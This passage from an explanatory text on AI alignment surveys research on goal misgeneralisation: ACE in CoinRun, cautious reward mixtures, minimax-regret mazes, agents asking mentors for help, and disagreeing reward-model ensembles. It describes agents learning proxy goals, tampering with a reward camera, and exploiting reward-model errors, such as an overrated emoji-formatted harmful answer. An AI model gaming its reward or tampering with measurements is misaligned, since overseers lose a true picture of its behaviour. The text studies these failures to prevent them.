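Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to a game agent in 2023, using ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They trained the agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, then had it explore 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. The agent mostly moved right and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

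The researchers tried two ways of using the candidates. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. In the other version, a person would see two game images, each with a high score under one candidate, and would pick the one that showed success, which provides one bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward. This took another 100,000 steps, very few compared with the 200 million of its original training.

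The researchers gave both versions the same 50,000-level test as the standard agent and the baseline.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline that keeps moving right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Agent maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Agent after one bit of human feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

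With so many levels, chance differences between levels would change these percentages by only a few tenths of a point. The agent's behaviour also suggests that its goal had changed. The standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, but the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and ended the level before the monsters could reach it.

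The experiment shows that a system can sometimes recover the intended reward function without any new reward data. But it covers only one game, and the researchers knew the two candidate reward functions in advance. They report one score per agent and omit the variation between seeds, which mattered a great deal in the coloured-shape mazes. They also don't compare ACE with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it's unclear whether the coins ACE missed were too hard to reach or its reward function was still slightly wrong.

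An outside researcher could not have repeated the work from the 2023 paper alone, because the algorithm was proprietary to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) has since given a training formula for ACE and describes the method as "patent pending". It is a successor to the CoinRun experiment rather than an independent replication, because the two teams overlap and the new experiments use image and text classifiers.

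In the published version, the user sets a minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the two heads should disagree. If there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures and the minimum is 10%, ACE selects the 50 pictures for which the first head is closest to answering "cow" and the second "camel", and the 50 closest to the reverse. It trains the heads to be more confident in those disagreements and leaves out the other 900 pictures. It repeats the selection during training, so a slight initial difference between the heads can grow until they are two distinct classifiers.

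This avoids penalising the right pair for agreeing on ordinary pictures. Across six datasets in which two features matched perfectly in training, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than the other methods when the features actually separated in 10% of cases, though its accuracy fell as that share rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at shares of 50% or more and poorly below that. The user therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often the features separate, which Daniels and colleagues suggest getting from the training results on unlabelled data. If the features never separate, any minimum above zero makes the heads disagree about something irrelevant.

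These comparisons used the correct test labels to match each head to a feature, so they show how well the right classifiers were represented among the heads, but not whether a person would have picked the right one. Daniels and colleagues also report competitive results on a task that involves detecting tampered measurements, which is closer to the problem of the box and the camera.

### Averaging, preparing for the worst, or asking

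A system may have to act before anyone has chosen between its candidate reward functions. Suppose the system trained on happy videos considers two reward functions equally likely, one for happy people and one for videos of them. It can fund one of three projects: a clinic, a studio full of smiling actors, or a clinic that also films its patients.

| Project | Reward for happy people | Reward for videos | Average | Worst case |
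|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Studio | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Filmed clinic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A system that maximises the average funds the studio, and one that maximises the worst case funds the filmed clinic. If the designers meant happy people, the studio is worth 0 to them and the filmed clinic is worth 5. Asking them would lead to the ordinary clinic, worth 8. Before the system asks, the expected value of choosing with the answer is $(8+12)/2 = 10$, compared with 6 for the studio, so it should be willing to give up as much as 4 points to ask.

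Averaging did reasonably well in CoinRun because an agent can often collect the coin and still reach the end of the level. It does badly when one candidate assigns a very large reward to something that is worthless under the other.

Both rules also depend on how we write down the rewards. If we divide all the video rewards by 10, averaging selects the ordinary clinic. If we instead add 10 to all of them, the worst-case rule selects it. Neither change would affect a system that pursued only videos. Anyone combining reward functions must therefore decide how to put them on a common scale, and the feedback may not settle this. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the rewards, so that each further gain under one candidate counts for less. In the example, this favours the filmed clinic even if we divide the video rewards by 10, but it works only when the rewards are positive.

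*Inverse reward design* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, 2017) applies the worst-case approach to reward functions that people write by hand. The system treats the written function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the training environment, not as a complete statement of the goal. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for taking short routes over grass and dirt, and the robot then meets lava. Because there was no lava in training, a reward function that makes lava terrible fits the evidence as well as one that makes it harmless. The robot considers a range of such functions and chooses the route that does best under the least favourable one, so it goes round the lava. To deal with the problem of scale, the method measures rewards against a common reference point.

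The drawback of this caution is that the robot would have avoided the unfamiliar ground even if it had been a better road. The robot also has to be able to tell lava from grass, since a robot that recognised only "ground" could not represent the difference.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a more general pessimistic agent in 2020. It considers a set of plausible models of the world, including models of where reward comes from, and judges each plan by the model under which the plan does worst. It can also hand a decision to a human mentor. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. It asks the mentor less and less often, and eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor.

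Such an agent would probably not hold the card up to the camera. With the earlier numbers, the worst case is $1{,}000 \times 0.6 = 600$ without the card and 599.9 with it, because holding it up lowers the total by 0.1. A pessimistic agent therefore doesn't run the experiment that an agent maximising expected reward would run. But the guarantee applies to an idealised agent whose set of possible models includes a true one, and no practical system can consider every possible model.

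Caution is less useful when the candidates are exact opposites. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, gives the example of a person who wants a high bank balance. Under another extrapolation, she wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. After that point, nothing is good under both rewards, and their average is zero for every balance.

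Armstrong replies that if she really planned to change her mind, her behaviour would probably show some trace of it, and the system should ignore sudden reversals that no evidence supports. This seems right for bank balances, but it relies again on the preference for simple explanations, which couldn't determine what the customer who always takes tea wants. Armstrong calls his cautious mixture a placeholder and accepts that it doesn't really work for strictly opposed values.

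Asking avoids these problems if the questions are good. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use questions to find the weights in a reward function that is a weighted sum of features. Their method keeps track of all the weights that fit a person's answers so far and narrows them down with further comparisons. If there were one unknown weight between 0 and 1, and each answer halved the remaining range, seven questions would reduce the range to less than 0.01. The person must first have included the right features, so Shi and Knox begin with a guided procedure for identifying the task's objectives.

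The form of the question also matters. Two pictures were enough in CoinRun because a person could see the coin in one of them. For the happy videos, a picture of a smiling person would score highly under both reward functions, so the system would have to ask about the choice between a clinic and a studio and explain what each would lead to. Armstrong says he strongly believes, but has not proved, that a system with a good model of the world would find "real people are happy" fairly easily as a candidate, since it fits the videos much better than something like share prices would.

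### When people have not decided

The designers of CoinRun knew that they meant the agent to get the coin, and someone who labels cows knows that a cow in a desert is still a cow. In such cases, the person already knows the answer when the system asks, and can give it with one bit of feedback. For other concepts, people may never have decided how to extend them to new situations. In the interview, Armstrong says that the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out.

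Armstrong also gives liberty as an example of a concept that may have no single clear extension to new situations. Someone might want to sign a contract that binds her to an employer for life. At present, refusing to enforce it protects her freedom to change her mind, which she may well come to want. If a drug could guarantee that she would never want to leave, two meanings of liberty would conflict. She should be free to take the drug and sign if liberty means respecting people's choices, but not if it means keeping people able to choose differently later. Most of us have had no reason to decide between these meanings, because no such drug has existed.

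A person would probably still answer the system's question, but the answer might be a new decision rather than a report of what they had meant all along. It could then depend on who answers and how the system describes the case. Armstrong similarly argues that one can tell a story that makes almost any behaviour seem to be what equality demands. A designer could check whether wording affects the answers by putting the same choice to people in different words. If their answers change, the system shouldn't treat any one of them as settling which reward function is correct.

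People have extended values well in the past. Armstrong cites the declaration that "all men are created equal", which was not intended to give women the vote, although a fairly direct line runs from it to the movement for women's suffrage. That extension took generations of argument, and many people opposed it at the time. Armstrong suggests that human rights have been relatively easy to extend partly because the boundary between humans and other animals is so clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, it would have been much harder to say who has these rights and what they include.

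For undecided values, Armstrong would again rely on a cautious mixture. He argues that people's values usually have diminishing returns, so a wide range of compromises between liberty and the absence of pain would produce very good worlds. Few plausible answers to the Mona Lisa question lead to a world without art or a world without people. An exact answer is therefore less urgent, provided that the system has generated the values people care about and that people can still revise the compromise. A mixture helps less with the lifelong contract, because the law must either enforce her promise or allow her to break it.

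## A maze in which an adversary moves the cheese

When designers know exactly what they want, they can have a program look for situations that reveal the system has learned something else. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues do this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner earns almost the full reward. They therefore train the mouse on mazes chosen by an *adversary*, a program that favours mazes in which the mouse does much worse than it could.

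### Levels that separate the two goals

A *level* consists of the maze's walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ under the intended goal.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. This happens when the cheese is in the corner, because the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns at least $C$ less than the best possible reward under the intended goal, setting aside the case where the shortfall is exactly $C$. The definition requires only "some" policy because policies that are optimal for the proxy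 goal can differ in how well they meet the intended one. One mouse could run to the corner and then fetch the cheese, which would satisfy both goals fairly well, while another that is equally good at reaching corners would stay there.

Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of those the mouse meets after deployment. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

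### Nearly optimal on average

Training rarely finds the very best policy. Suppose it stops at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ after deployment:

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

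Here $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels. The proof uses a mouse that always goes to the corner. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

Suppose distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of training ($\alpha = 0.001$) and all of deployment ($\beta = 1$), training stops within 1% of the optimum ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), and the corner-seeker loses more than half of the maximum reward in each distinguishing level ($C = 0.5$). The corner-seeker then loses at most 0.001 on average in training, a tenth of what the stopping rule allows, but more than 0.5 after deployment. If distinguishing levels made up over 2% of training, it would lose more than $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ on average in training, which could then no longer stop at this policy.

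As with the earlier result on ambiguous training environments, this shows that misgeneralisation can happen and gives no probability for it.

### Nearly optimal in the worst case

The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret in the levels where that regret is greatest. The regret in a level is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

and *minimax regret* training looks for the policy that minimises $\max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$, where the adversary may choose any mixture of levels. According to the second theorem, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum satisfies

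$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could be optimal in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. In the example, the mouse loses at most 0.01 after deployment, which rules out the corner-seeker however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training set. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by some amount, the most the mouse can lose grows by the same amount.

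The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but its condition is hard to meet. Coming within 1% of the best policy in the worst level is much harder than coming within 1% on average, so the same $\varepsilon$ requires far more successful training. A designer who wants protection against every possible change in the mixture of levels has to meet this condition anyway. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in every mixture only if it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

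The guarantee weakens when the mouse can't see everything. Two levels might look identical, with the cheese behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse might have only one chance to open a door. No policy can then get its worst-case regret below 0.5. So a mouse can have a regret of 0.5 in a quite different level, where it could easily do better, and still count as minimax optimal. In the example, the bound on the loss after deployment rises from 0.01 to 0.51, so the theorem no longer excludes every corner-seeker.

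*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning does stall in this way. Once the agent reaches the limit, the adversary keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible. The paper proposes a refinement that keeps the worst-case guarantee and continues to improve the agent in the other levels.

### How the adversary exposes the corner-seeker

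The idea of training an agent on levels chosen for high regret comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which was about making agents more capable in unfamiliar levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noticed that it should also affect which goal an agent learns. In their mazes, each step of delay reduces the reward for the cheese by 0.1%. The corner-seeker's regret in three sample levels would be:

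| Level | Best possible reward | Corner-seeker's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 30 steps away | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that looks for high regret picks the second level. The mouse then trains there and can reduce its regret only by going to the cheese.

An adversary that looked for low reward would do badly, because the second and third levels both give the corner-seeker 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested this kind of adversary. Usually around 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable, and about 18% were ordinary corner levels. The mouse got so little reward that it didn't even learn to reach cheese in the corner.

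Real adversaries can't search every possible level, so the experiments used two practical methods. The simpler one, *prioritised level replay*, samples new levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the mouse's regret in each, and keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest regret in a buffer for training. If 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, a random batch of 4,096 contains about four. In ordinary training, such levels would remain 0.1% of the mouse's practice. With prioritised level replay, they stay in the buffer for as long as the mouse does badly in them, while levels it has mastered drop out.

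The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels in the buffer, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, so it can turn one useful level into many similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't create the first one.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward in a level. One version used the highest reward the mouse had earned in that level. The other used an exact solution that the researchers computed for each maze, which is possible only in simple games.

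### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with *domain randomisation*, the standard practice of training on new levels from a fixed mixture. Besides the corner maze, they built a maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy goal is "go to the dish", and a version of the keys and chests game. In that game, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

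With domain randomisation, the agent misgeneralised in the corner maze and in keys and chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralisation. The misgeneralising agents still did well on ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they reached the corner, took the dish or carried surplus keys. They were therefore still competent but had learned the wrong goal.

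In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. In most cases the adversary trained the mouse on a much higher proportion of distinguishing levels than the original mixture contained, which supports the theory's explanation.

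The adversarial methods use more computing because they try out levels before choosing among them. A run in the corner maze took about 80 minutes on one GPU, compared with 40 for domain randomisation. But extra training time doesn't fully explain their advantage. In the dish maze, the researchers continued domain randomisation for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. It gradually stopped misgeneralising when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. With fewer such levels, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

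Another test in the dish maze shows how much the learned goal depends on inductive bias. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers had deliberately marked the dish in six of them and the cheese in only one. When they marked the dish only once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. With more copies, domain randomisation was much more likely to produce the wrong goal, but the adversary still found the distinguishing levels about as often. A designer who doesn't know which features a network will favour has some reason to prefer a method less sensitive to that bias.

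### Where the adversary failed

Every method that relied on sampling failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough. At one in 100,000, the adversary has to sample about 24 buffers' worth of new levels to expect one distinguishing level, and at zero it never finds any. ACCEL did succeed at zero when the researchers let its edits put the cheese anywhere. This is encouraging, but someone had to decide that edits could move the cheese. That is easier than suspecting the corner in particular, which a choice test on a trained agent requires. The search is still limited to differences that the designers have built into the level generator, and the theorem covers only levels in that space.

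In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation, probably because the mouse seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests. If it has never opened more than one of the three chests in a level, and still opens one, its estimated regret there is 0, even though it could open two more. The adversary then discards the levels that the mouse needs to train on. Computing regret exactly meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for every level, which wouldn't be feasible in a complex game.

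One agent from each training set-up ran the same maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents trained with more advanced methods succeeded in more positions, but even some agents that did well on average failed when the cheese was in particular squares.

### When the reward is missing or wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once the adversary has found distinguishing levels, designers can train the system on them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. Both assumptions hold in the maze because a line of code checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but either could fail when the reward comes from people.

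Suppose a reward model scores the mouse instead, and people have only judged videos in which the cheese was in the corner. If the reward model has learned to give high scores for reaching the corner, the corner-seeker's regret is 0 in every level according to those scores. The adversary would find nothing, because it detects conflicts between the mouse's behaviour and the reward function, and here the two agree.

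Wrong feedback is worse than missing feedback. In the box-and-camera example, an agent that leaves the camera alone while the box displays 0.6 has a regret of 0.4 per step, because holding up the card would give it a reward of 1. An adversary seeking high regret would select such situations, and training would teach the agent to use the card.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in rare cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain there. One way to do this is to have a system generate several candidate reward functions and ask which is meant. They also expect their method to improve as AI systems do, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing rare situations. That seems plausible, but finding more of these situations doesn't supply the correct reward for them.

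Regret also treats a missed benefit the same as damage, which is why Marklund and colleagues don't use it to define catastrophe. For example, an agent might raise the value of one level from 0 to 0.4 when it could have reached 1, and lower the value of another from 0.5, its maximum, to 0. The regret is 0.6 in the first level and 0.5 in the second, so the adversary would choose the first, even though the agent does some good there.

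### Asking a mentor in an unfamiliar situation

If no situation that distinguishes between the reward functions is available before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), using a CoinRun agent that had learned to ignore the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, served as the mentor. At each time step, the first agent could choose its own action or ask the mentor for one. The researchers compared rules for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

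Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. One of them made the agent ask for help whenever the probability it gave to its most likely action fell below a threshold. The agent reached the coin more often with any of the five rules than without help, and the rules did about equally well. But it mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level.

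This is understandable, because the agent had learned to move right and could usually tell how. An agent with the wrong goal can still be quite certain about its next move.

Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unfamiliar situations directly, by training an *anomaly detector* on what the agent had encountered in training. The detector learns to map familiar observations into a small sphere, and the agent asks for help when a new observation falls too far from the centre. The detector was only slightly better than the uncertainty rules when it took the game's images as input, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when it took the agent's internal representation of the image instead.

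However, an agent that asked for help at random times clearly beat the uncertainty rules and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin. The anomaly detector that used the internal representation also triggered requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no link between these requests and the appearance of the coin. So the benefit of asking for help in these experiments is poor evidence that the agent had detected anything wrong.

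To see how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two rules directly on the test levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. Both did far better than the other rules, and better than the mentor playing alone. The rule given the game's image triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The rule given only the agent's internal representation triggered them in 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% without one. It seemed to do so near ledges, where coins often were and where the agent might jump over them.

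Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a rule might ignore available information, but it fits the earlier finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to a CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward. The agent never needed to recognise coins in training. If it can't represent the feature that separates the two goals, no rule that relies on its internal state can trigger a query about that feature.

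*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, found similar problems in a wider range of tasks. It compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, and penalised the agent for each request. No method was the best in more than 3 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 environments, a rule trained with access to the test conditions did much better than any method without that access. Most of the tests made the task harder or changed how it looked but didn't separate two goals, so the results are more about asking for help in general than about misgeneralised goals.

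The study offers a way to choose between rules before a mentor is available. The researchers trained a deliberately weak copy of the agent on a few levels and let it ask the full agent for help in the training environment. Rules that worked well for this pair usually worked well in the real test. Generating good candidate rules was a bigger problem than choosing among them.

### How often an agent has to ask

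Asking for help matters most when a mistake is irreversible. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how an agent can keep this overall chance high with a limited number of questions. It proves that, in general, an agent that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

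The outlook is more hopeful when the mentor's behaviour is learnable, meaning that an agent could learn to predict it from a stream of examples if mistakes did no harm. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for such cases. As the agent runs longer, the share of steps on which it asks for help and its extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why this standard is demanding. In ordinary learning, an agent that made 32 mistakes in 1,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million would count as a success, because its error rate fell from 3.2% to 0.1%. If any mistake could be fatal, the longer run would be much more dangerous, so the total extra risk has to approach zero, not just the average per step. Even an agent that meets this standard is only about as safe as its mentor, and a mentor who can't tell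 which actions are dangerous gives it little protection.

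## Reward models that agree on test data and disagree in use

Unlike the mouse in the maze, which got its reward from a line of code, a chat assistant usually gets its reward from a reward model. Training the same reward model twice on the same comparisons can produce two conflicting reward functions. Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. This test can't distinguish reward functions that differ only on kinds of answers that nobody has compared.

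### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same test score

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size they studied. They first pretrained five copies of a language model on a large body of general text. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human judgements, again changing only the seed.

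One task was to summarise Reddit posts. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with people's choices on held-out comparisons 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. These results would give a developer little reason to prefer one model to another.

The differences appeared when the researchers used the models to select summaries. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows the average score of the selected summary, first from the model that selected it and then from the other reward models.

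| Who scores the selected summary | 1 candidate | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that selected it | 0.67 | 2.16 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Models with a different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 1.81 | 2.35 |

When one reward model selected summaries, its own scores showed a gain of 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than 2.21, when scored by models with different pretraining. Given the same 16 summaries, two models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't. With 64 summaries, these figures fell to 43% and 26%. The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed, although it had nothing to do with the human feedback.

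These models were small by current standards, but reward models with similar test scores can still differ greatly in use. *R-Align* (2026) trains the same language model against each of two reward models with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but answer quality kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. The two reward models differed in more than their seeds, so this result isolates the cause less clearly.

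Test scores can also exaggerate the differences between reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark led to similarly good language models. Whether the reward model and the language model were built from the same starting model mattered much more. When they were not, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

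Suppose a reward model greatly overrates 2% of the answers that a language model writes. These errors barely affect its accuracy on a test of random answers. But best-of-64 selection goes wrong whenever at least one of the 64 answers is overrated, which has a probability of $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%.

Reinforcement learning can increase the disagreement because it changes the answers the language model gives. When the reward model overrates an answer, training makes such answers more common. The reward model then scores more and more answers unlike those in its training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' rankings diverged further during this training, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak.

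### A small error and the largest possible regret

Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask when a low test error guarantees low regret. Their summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), describes a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. People have trained the reward model to penalise helpful answers to such requests, but a harmful answer can be written in many styles, and one that replaces every space with a cat emoji would be very rare in the training data.

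Numbers show how little such a mistake affects the average error:

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions in plain English | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with cat emojis | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is $0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the instructions with emojis, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. A test set of 1,000 random answers has a 37% chance of containing no answer that gives the instructions with emojis.

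Fluri and colleagues do prove that a low enough error is safe, provided that every action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data. In the example, the average error would have to be below 0.001, which is too small to raise the emoji answer above the refusal. But the rarer the rarest answer is, the lower the error must be. If there are 10,000 harmful styles, at least one must make up no more than a ten-thousandth of any dataset. A reward model could wrongly give that style a reward of 2 with an average error of at most 0.0002. For any given error, if enough bad policies have no behaviour in common, no data distribution is safe.

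One might expect the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent this, since that model almost never writes in cat emojis. Fluri and colleagues prove that it may not. The best policy under the usual penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model nearly always refuses and gives the emoji answer once in a million times. With a learned reward of 3 for that answer, 1 for refusing, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of the emoji answer become

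$$10^{-6} \times e^{(3-1)/0.1} \approx 485 \text{ to } 1.$$

The trained chatbot would give the emoji answer 99.8% of the time. If the comparisons used answers from the starting model, only about two in every million would include it, so misjudging it would hardly change the test score.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. They offer the mismatch as one possible explanation of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The seed experiments make the concern more realistic, because in them ordinary training produced reward models whose differences mattered mainly after optimisation.

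### Combining several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several, called an *ensemble*, and compare their scores. When the scores differ widely, the developer can ask a person to judge the answer. The developer can also train the system on a combined score, such as the average or the lowest. Using the lowest is more cautious, because a bad answer then gets a high combined score only if every model overrates it. If each of five models had an independent 2% chance of overrating an answer, all five would overrate it only about once in 300 million cases.

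Comparisons identify only the differences between a reward model's scores, so their overall level is arbitrary. This is harmless for a single model but can cause problems when scores from several models are combined. One model might give two answers 2 and 1 while another gives them 101 and 103. If the lowest score is used, it always comes from the first model, and the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the scores in each comparison close to zero.

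Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. A larger reward model scored the results. When the ensembles selected the best of 64 summaries by average score, the larger model scored the selected summary above the starting model's ordinary output 90.0% of the time with different pretraining seeds and 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. Selecting by the lowest score, a more cautious rule, reduced the 90.0% to 88.3%, though it helped slightly with the smallest models.

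The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning. The table shows the judge's average score for an assistant trained for helpfulness with the smallest reward models. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| Penalty for drifting, λ | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

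As the penalty weakened, the assistant trained against a single reward model became much worse. Training against the ensemble with different pretraining seeds allowed more optimisation before quality fell, and with larger reward models the scores kept rising over this range. However, the judge was trained on the same human data as the reward models and may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model not trained on this data also rated the ensembles' answers higher, but it detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

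The average and the lowest score are two ends of a range. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from one formula for a cautious reward,

$$\tilde r = -c \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/c}\right],$$

where the average is over the plausible rewards for an answer. A very large $c$ gives the ordinary average, and a $c$ close to 0 gives the lowest score. Suppose four models give an answer 3 and the fifth gives it −4, while all five give another answer 1. The disputed answer has an average of 1.6 and a lowest score of −4. Its cautious reward is 1.15 at $c = 10$, still above the undisputed answer, but −2.39 at $c = 1$. A developer therefore has to decide how much one dissenting model should count, and the formula doesn't settle that.

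### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but roughly half of the assistant's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. News summaries rewarded for factual consistency with the article became short and left out numbers.

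The Reddit comparisons help to explain the longer summaries. The summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, which fits both a reward for including the important points and a reward for length. Suppose five reward models each add between 0.18 and 0.22 points per extra sentence. Ten extra sentences would raise even the lowest of the five scores by at least 1.8 points, so optimising the lowest score also rewards padding. The lists are more troubling because they were no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, so a developer who checked the data for a preference for lists would not have found one.

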